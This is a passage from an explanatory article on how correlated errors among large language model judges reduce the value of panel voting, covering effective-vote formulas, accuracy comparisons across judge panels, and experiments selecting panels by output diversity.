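The second factor is the group version of overlap that Tieman and Markou use. Researchers need to measure it on the group itself, unless they make assumptions about how errors arise.

*LLMs as a Jury* makes such an assumption. In its model, questions vary in difficulty, and systems that are wrong choose independently among the same tempting wrong answers. The model uses the systems' accuracy, the correlation between their errors and the distribution of their wrong answers to predict how often all four systems will give the same wrong answer. The prediction matched the observed rate on GPQA (3.0%) and was close on MMLU-Pro (15.5% predicted, 14.3% observed). On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems,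 the model predicted 2.2%, but the observed rate was 4.0%.

### Nine judges with about two independent votes

Correlated errors also make a panel's agreement less informative than the number of votes suggests. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

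Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = M ÷ [1 + (M − 1) × ρ]

Here M is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, counting only whether each answer is right or wrong. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18. This means the panel's average error rate on an item varies about as much as the average for two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

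The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, since those seven judges had 1.93 effective votes. The three most strongly correlated pairs in the full panel all came from different companies.

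The number of effective votes shouldn't be used to choose a panel, because it leaves out how accurate the judges are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which judges were asked to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
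|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes had the most accurate majority. The undetected-error formula explains why high correlation did so little harm. When judges choose between only two responses, any two who are both wrong have picked the same one, so overlap is always 1 and every joint error goes unnoticed. At the panels' average accuracies and correlations, two of the open-weight judges would both be wrong on about 16% of the response pairs, compared with about 5% for two judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

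On another dataset, where the same three frontier judges averaged only 71%, their vote was right 68.0% of the time. The mixed panel's vote was right 71.3% of the time, although its 11 members averaged 67%. Less correlated judges can therefore improve a vote when the strongest judges are not much more accurate than the rest.

### Choosing panels whose members write differently

If shared errors weaken votes, choosing models that share fewer of them should help. Tieman and Markou tested this with a measure of diversity that doesn't use benchmark answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how differently each pair of models generated text, based on how poorly their responses compressed together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they subtracted the value expected from randomly shuffled versions of the same texts.

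They then scored all 501,942 possible panels of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. They compared these with panels whose members were about equally accurate. They matched the panels on half of each benchmark's questions and counted votes on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. A small adjustment removed the remaining differences in accuracy.

Across ten benchmarks, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the matched panels. The diverse panels also gave slightly more correct majority answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer had three votes.

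The benefit depends on how many votes an answer needs. The table gives the difference between diverse and matched panels per 100 questions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Voting rule | Wrong answers, diverse and matched | Difference in wrong answers | Difference in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | 14.6 and 15.7 | −1.10 (−1.61 to −0.59) | +1.23 (0.61 to 1.85) |
| At least 3 of 5 | 11.4 and 12.7 | −1.26 (−2.17 to −0.35) | +0.84 (0.10 to 1.57) |
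| At least 4 of 5 | 5.0 and 5.7 | −0.77 (−1.69 to 0.14) | −1.04 (−1.94 to −0.14) |
| All 5 | 1.4 and 1.9 | −0.44 (−1.07 to 0.18) | −0.17 (−0.93 to 0.58) |

Diversity helped under the two most lenient rules, where the other members can outvote those who share an error. When four votes were required, the diverse panels mainly answered fewer questions. They gave only about 0.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 than matched panels that answered the same number of questions. The results for unanimous votes are too uncertain to show whether diversity helped or hurt.

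The effect is modest even under majority voting. Diverse panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, and a large part of that reduction came from Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Wrong answers also fell on each of the other nine benchmarks, by an average of about 0.9 per 100.

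Tieman and Markou suggest that the gains are small partly because current models differ so little. Their voting experiment uses the same 38 models and ten benchmarks as their analysis of pairs, so it doesn't show whether the method works on new models or benchmarks. It also compares panels only with other panels, so a diverse panel could beat a matched one and still do worse than its best member, as the 15 models did on Colombian law.
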